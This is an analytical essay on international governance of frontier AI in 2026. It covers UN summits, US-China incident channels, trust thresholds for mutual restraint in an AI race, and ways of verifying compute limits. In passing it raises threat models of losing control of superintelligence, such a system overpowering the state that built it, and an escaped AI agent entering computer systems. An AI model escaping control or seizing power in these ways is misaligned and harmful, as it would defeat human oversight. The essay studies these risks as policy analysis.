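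On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that common rules would be hard to apply partly because high-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six. The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

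The change between Geneva in July and Bridgetown in November suggests that the incidents made a difference. More leaders now talk about controlling frontier AI, and they have made specific proposals. But it is impossible to say how much of the change the incidents caused, because AI also became more capable in those months, and in September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments at the UN to cooperate on safety (Slashdot, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

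Leicht claimed that middle powers care less about AI than the two leading powers do. That now looks out of date, but his point about leverage has held up better. Leaders of countries without frontier developers had little to lose by signing the call, so it is unclear whether they signed because new evidence had changed their minds.

The companies' requests for rules count against the Chatham House argument that firms will resist regulation. American producers accepted the international limits in the Montreal Protocol partly because they feared national rules that would not bind their competitors. An AI developer that wants to slow down but fears being overtaken has a similar reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may instead use safety concerns to keep out competitors. The industry is also divided,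 and Mediafax reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta favour continued rapid development.

France has suggested using market access to change the incentives. President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The ozone treaty similarly used trade restrictions, but the countries outside it did not control the technology that everyone else wanted. An AI coalition without the United States and China would be threatening to shut out the best products, which would hurt its own hospitals and businesses. The threat is more believable if it covers only a few cheap requirements, such as independent testing, that a company would accept to keep its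 European customers.

### Whether a worse crisis would be enough

Supporters of the crisis argument can fairly say that the incidents were too small to count, since nobody died and the four features were only partly present. But this defence makes the theory hard to test, because anyone can explain away a weak response by saying the crisis was not bad enough. The history that Wilkinson and colleagues cite is also less encouraging than they suggest.

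One case Wilkinson and colleagues discuss is WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. They say it helped to clarify which state behaviour in cyberspace is unacceptable. But the UN's voluntary norms had covered critical infrastructure since 2015, and talks on those norms broke down the month after WannaCry. Britain improved its own defences, but Wilkinson and colleagues also say that the attack produced minimal international governance.

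Chernobyl is a better example. Within five months of the accident in 1986, governments had adopted two conventions requiring states to give early notice of nuclear accidents and help the countries affected, but neither required anyone to close a reactor. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments did impose real burdens on banks, but all the major economies had just suffered heavy losses and none expected its banks to give it a military advantage.

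A larger AI accident could therefore produce agreement on reporting and testing fairly quickly. Agreeing to limit capabilities would be harder, because the accident would also show how powerful the technology was. The atomic bombings of August 1945 made many people want international control, but that same month Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The accident would also have to happen early enough for governments to act.

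The United States and China refused to sign the September call, but their refusal does not show which obstacle is holding them back. The call combined modest steps, such as sharing incident reports, with compulsory testing and a possible new institution, so a government might have objected to only one part. Their response to an offer to exchange only incident reports would be more revealing. If the reports left out technical secrets, a country would lose little by taking part even if its rival cheated, so a refusal would suggest that it did not much want to cooperate. Refusal to accept a limit on capabilities is harder to interpret, because a government that wanted the limit might still refuse for fear that its rival would secretly break it.

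## Whether rival states could trust an agreement on AI

A government that wanted to limit AI would still have to decide whether to believe a rival that promised to do the same. The confidence it needed would depend on how badly it expected a race to go, and would have to come from what inspectors, satellites and informants could find out.

### The argument for a trust dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States should race to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman examine what else his premises imply, without assessing whether superintelligence is likely. For superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt slower progress. Superintelligence would also have to be able to stop a rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Governments would have to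 be rational, put survival first, and understand all this.

A rival that accepted these premises would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman identify three ways the United States could avoid an attack. The rival might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but its data centres would probably be too large to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. Better security would not help, because a rival that could not steal the research would have more reason to attack.

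Winning an AI race would also be dangerous for the winner. A system that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the state that built it, and if its abilities grew suddenly, the state would have little time to make it controllable. Even if the state could control the system, the few people directing it could use it to seize power at home. That risk gives citizens good reason to oppose a race, but it gives little to leaders who expect to direct the system themselves.

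Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table matches their text only if the second number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.) With these payoffs, the formula for how much trust restraint requires implies that a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. They therefore argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

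Another of their examples leads to a very different answer. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice. The United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

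The two examples differ on what happens to a state that races alone. In the first, it does almost as badly as a state that loses the race, while in the second it has a 90% chance of coming through unharmed. The table below shows how the answer changes with a government's forecast. A state gets 1 if it comes through safely and 0 if it suffers war, defeat or loss of control. A state that holds back while its rival races always gets 0. A state that races risks war even if its rival is not racing, because the rival might attack to stop the project.

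| Chance of losing control | Chance that racing causes a war | Chance of beating a rival that also races | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 100% | 90% |
| 10% | None | 50% | 82% |
| 2% | None | 50% | 96% |
| None | 20% | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 56% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 25% |

A government that sees a 2% chance of losing control of AI and no risk of war must be 96% sure its rival will hold back before it does the same, which is more certainty than any inspection system is likely to provide. If it dismisses both dangers, it will hold back only if it is certain. But a government that thinks AI is perfectly controllable and sees a 20% chance that racing will cause a war needs to be only 67% sure. So a government that doubts it could lose control of AI can still face a trust dilemma, provided it takes the risk of war seriously.

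The figures also depend on the assumption that governments want only to be safe. Suppose a government values winning at 1.2 because it wants to dominate its rivals. With a 2% chance of losing control and no risk of war, racing against a restrained rival is worth about 1.18, more than the 1 it would get from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the government would race even if it trusted its rival to hold back. If racing also carries a one in five risk of war, its value falls to 0.94, less than that of mutual restraint, and the situation is an assurance game again.

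### Whether China is racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise warn that a country that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. They are less sure about the war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival for running data centres. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

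James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to a 2025 RAND volume on the AI race, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, superintelligence would not give a state a decisive military advantage. A state could then survive a rival breaking an agreement, so it would need less trust to enter one. But the rival would also have less reason to attack an AI project, so the fear of war would do less to discourage racing.

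The larger disagreement is about China. Katzke and Futerman analyse what would happen if the United States and China both considered racing, whereas Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They find less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and companies linked to the United States, many in the technology industry, have promoted almost all the talk of a Chinese race. If so, American fear of China rests partly on a mistaken forecast, like the belief in a large Soviet lead in missiles, and acting on it could start the race. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence concerns what China says and does in public. That evidence would look the same if China had a well-hidden project.

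American aims are unclear too. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he wants more than safety. But they also note that his government loosened its rules to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the United States were in an all-out race.

Rendall and colleagues put more hope in sharing safety research than in a treaty limiting AI. No state wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away methods that prevent it, as the United States did with simple locks for nuclear weapons. But sharing these methods could also make restraint harder. In the table of trust thresholds, with no risk of war, research that cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 2% would make a race safer but raise the trust needed for restraint from 82% to 96%. Sharing safety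 methods is therefore clearly sensible if a race is coming anyway, but less clearly so if an agreement is achievable.

### What an agreement would have to check

Under one proposal, training that uses about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would trigger scrutiny. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so inspectors would be looking for something like 32,000 chips running for 90 days and drawing around 45 megawatts, as much as more than 35,000 American homes. A cheat with only 1,000 chips would need about eight years to complete the same run.

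| Check | What it would reveal | What it would miss | What secrets it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at the factory and tracking them | How much computing power each country has | Chips sold before the count began, smuggled chips and secret factories | Who buys chips, including armed forces |
| Watching data centres from satellites | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | What the computers are doing, and small sites | Almost nothing that rivals cannot already see |
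| Examining records of what chips have computed | Large training runs | Runs on undeclared chips, and copies of existing models | The size and timing of projects, and perhaps the models themselves |
| Visiting data centres | Whether a site matches its owner's declaration | Sites nobody declared | Technical designs, customers' data and military uses |
| Spying | Undeclared sites and secret plans | Well-guarded projects | Anything the spies find, whether or not it concerns the agreement |
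| Encouraging whistleblowers | Secret projects, including research that needs few chips | Small, loyal teams | Whatever the employee knows |

Counting chips is practical because few companies can make the most advanced ones, and those companies depend on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer. But Chinese companies already make AI chips with older equipment, so a count that covered only the leading factories would become less complete each year.

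Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, because military and civilian uses look alike and are found throughout the economy. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, which they expect to stand out because they would need the largest data centres. This part of their case is weak because companies now build enormous data centres for ordinary commercial products.

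An AI agreement could borrow the Acheson-Lilienthal approach and ban every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Such a rule would be easier to check than one that allowed large runs for approved purposes, but it would stop useful projects.

To measure the size of a training run, inspectors need to know what the chips were used for, and in 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Their owner would later have to describe the training that produced those records, and inspectors would repeat parts of the computation to see whether the description was true. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a banned run. Inspectors who examined 100 of the declared chips at random would have a 96% chance of picking at least one used in the run.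 They could not detect a run this way if the country used only chips it had never declared.

Site visits raise the same conflict between transparency and security that has limited other arms control. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training computers away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could enter one building without seeing the other. This would protect military secrets but not commercial ones. A company's training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and an inspector who knew enough to judge them would also know enough to copy them.

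Spying needs no permission, but a government that breaks into a rival's computers to check for cheating looks like one trying to steal its models. It may also be unable to show its evidence to other countries without revealing how it got it. Whistleblowers are more persuasive, but fewer people come forward if they fear punishment. If each of 500 people on a secret project had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance to a tenth of that, the overall chance would fall to 22%. China could therefore expect to learn more from American employees and journalists than the United States could learn from Chinese ones, and American negotiators would probably want more inspections in return.

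Katzke and Futerman expect several imperfect checks to combine into a strong system. Three checks that each catch half of all violations would together miss only one in eight, if they failed independently. But a hidden site with undeclared chips would escape the chip count, the computing records and the inspectors, leaving only satellites, spies and whistleblowers to detect it.

Technical progress would also weaken the checks over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, the run that once took 32,000 chips for 90 days would take about 1,000 chips for the same period after five years. The inspectors who sampled 100 of a million chips would then have about a 10% chance of finding one used in the run, down from 96%. Negotiators would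 have to keep lowering the limit until it covered much ordinary computing, or restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Research is much harder to check than training, because a small team can do part of it with few chips and no special building.

### How far chips resemble enriched uranium

Many proposals for checking chips borrow from the control of nuclear material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The resemblance is strongest in the supply chain. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical objects that large projects need and few organisations can produce, so they are more practical to control than ideas or data.

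Chips are harder to monitor than uranium once they leave the factory. Uranium's radioactivity helps inspectors detect it, while chips give off nothing distinctive. Fuel for most power reactors contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, so inspectors can look for material enriched beyond what a reactor needs. Chips have no comparable mark, since the same chip can serve a chatbot one day and train a banned model the next. A bigger difference is that a thief can copy a trained model without limit, unlike a bomb, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Counting chips would therefore do little to contain a dangerous model after a leak.

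Private ownership also makes inspection harder. Governments ran the first bomb programmes and could open their plants if they chose, whereas companies own most leading AI systems and have trade secrets to protect. But governments can oblige companies to admit inspectors, as they have done at private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the late 1990s. The wide civilian use of AI is a harder problem, because a limit on chips would affect hospitals and banks as well as weapons laboratories.

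Stalin's crash programme shows that states were not united in their response to Hiroshima, although some of the works Hatz reviews also contrast such unity with today's disagreement about AI. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose work she summarises, offer a better comparison. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. China and the United States have no similar shared idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

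Researchers draw different conclusions from these differences. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that governments could make checking an AI treaty about as manageable as past nuclear verification if they focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Others in the review doubt that anyone can verify software so thoroughly, and suggest relying on norms and voluntary openness. Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even when it shows that a nuclear method would fail for AI. That is true, but it doesn't give negotiators a method to use instead. She also selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations, so her review cannot show how many researchers find the comparison unhelpful.

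### How hard an agreement would be

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends the institute's proposal for an international halt to advances in AI capabilities, probably led by the United States and China. The halt would cover research as well as training, so a country that cheated would have to hide years of preparation, not just one large training run. To show that rivals could cooperate on this, the essay cites past alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, Churchill supported the Soviet Union against Hitler, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI expects a halt to cost far less than the Second World War, which took more than 40% of American output at its peak.

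MIRI imagines that one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other is uncertain enough to pause. If both thought loss of control was at least 50% likely, they would be near the bottom row of the table of trust thresholds, where a 25% chance that the other side will show restraint is enough. The proposal is therefore plausible for governments that hold those beliefs, but, as the last section showed, the American and Chinese governments do not act as if they do.

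The wartime examples are less encouraging than MIRI suggests. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany until Germany invaded it in 1941, and the United States entered the war only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. If governments unite against AI only after it does comparable harm, they may be too late. MIRI concedes that the threat may not yet be clear enough and is not external in the way an enemy army is. Unlike wartime allies, members of an AI coalition would also need to stop each other from creating the threat, because each might hope to build superintelligence safely by itself.

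Some doubters think the obstacles are political. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, says the modest results of the September summit between Trump and Xi may be close to the most that current relations allow. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither is keen to stop. An accident or a change of leader could alter these conditions, but the effect of better algorithms on verification would be harder to avoid. Others question whether restraint is worth having. Rendall and colleagues cite Sarah Kreps, who argues in a chapter of the same RAND volume as Fearon's that faster development could make relations between rivals more stable.

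Grace thinks people have given up too early. She names four heads of AI companies (Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) who are building AI as fast as they can while saying it could soon be a huge danger. She asks whether these four, if they decided together to pause, would really fail to win over the other people they needed or to work out how to police it. She accepts that one of those people is China's leader, but asks what would stop them from talking to him and offering him something he wants.

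Her argument is a series of questions, so it does not show that coordination would be easy, but it does show how little anyone had tried. Altman and Amodei have since made an appeal at the United Nations, which is much less than a joint pause. One difficulty she underrates is the number of companies involved. If six companies had to hold back and each was independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all six would is only 53%. The American industry is divided, and Chinese developers would also have to stop. A company that pauses voluntarily cannot inspect its competitors, so governments would eventually need to do so.

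### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials have begun with steps that need almost no verification. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The two sides held a first session during trade talks in the United States in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of Xi's state visit on 25 September, the governments announced a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents and further talks on AI's risks and benefits, with a round planned for November.

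Both governments confirmed these points, China's through Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They disagreed mildly about what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to speak of "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry still called it artificial intelligence and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. The governments differ more over international governance. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese spokesman says the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for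 caution at APEC summit*.

The incident channel is close to the narrow exchange of incident reports that would test whether the two governments want to cooperate at all. That both accepted it is a modest sign that they do. But the White House announcement gave no opening date and left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would disclose, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted.

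Experts interviewed by VOA suggested how to fill the gaps. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said an obvious trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

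Even with these details settled, a government might stay silent about an embarrassing accident. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl disaster only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. An escaped AI agent emits no radiation for neighbouring countries to detect, though the owners of the computers it enters may notice it.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the governments were setting up the channel and expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods would help with any later agreement, because governments that measure danger differently cannot easily agree on a limit. No public account of the November round seems to have appeared by the end of the month.

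Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024, about decisions to fire nuclear weapons. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer than Bessent's. According to that account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions.

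Neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping a promise to involve people in military decisions. An officer who approves every recommendation from a computer within two seconds is taking part in the decision, and an outsider could not tell him from an officer who considers each one carefully.

Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they give China another reason to make its own chips, in factories that foreign inspectors have never seen.
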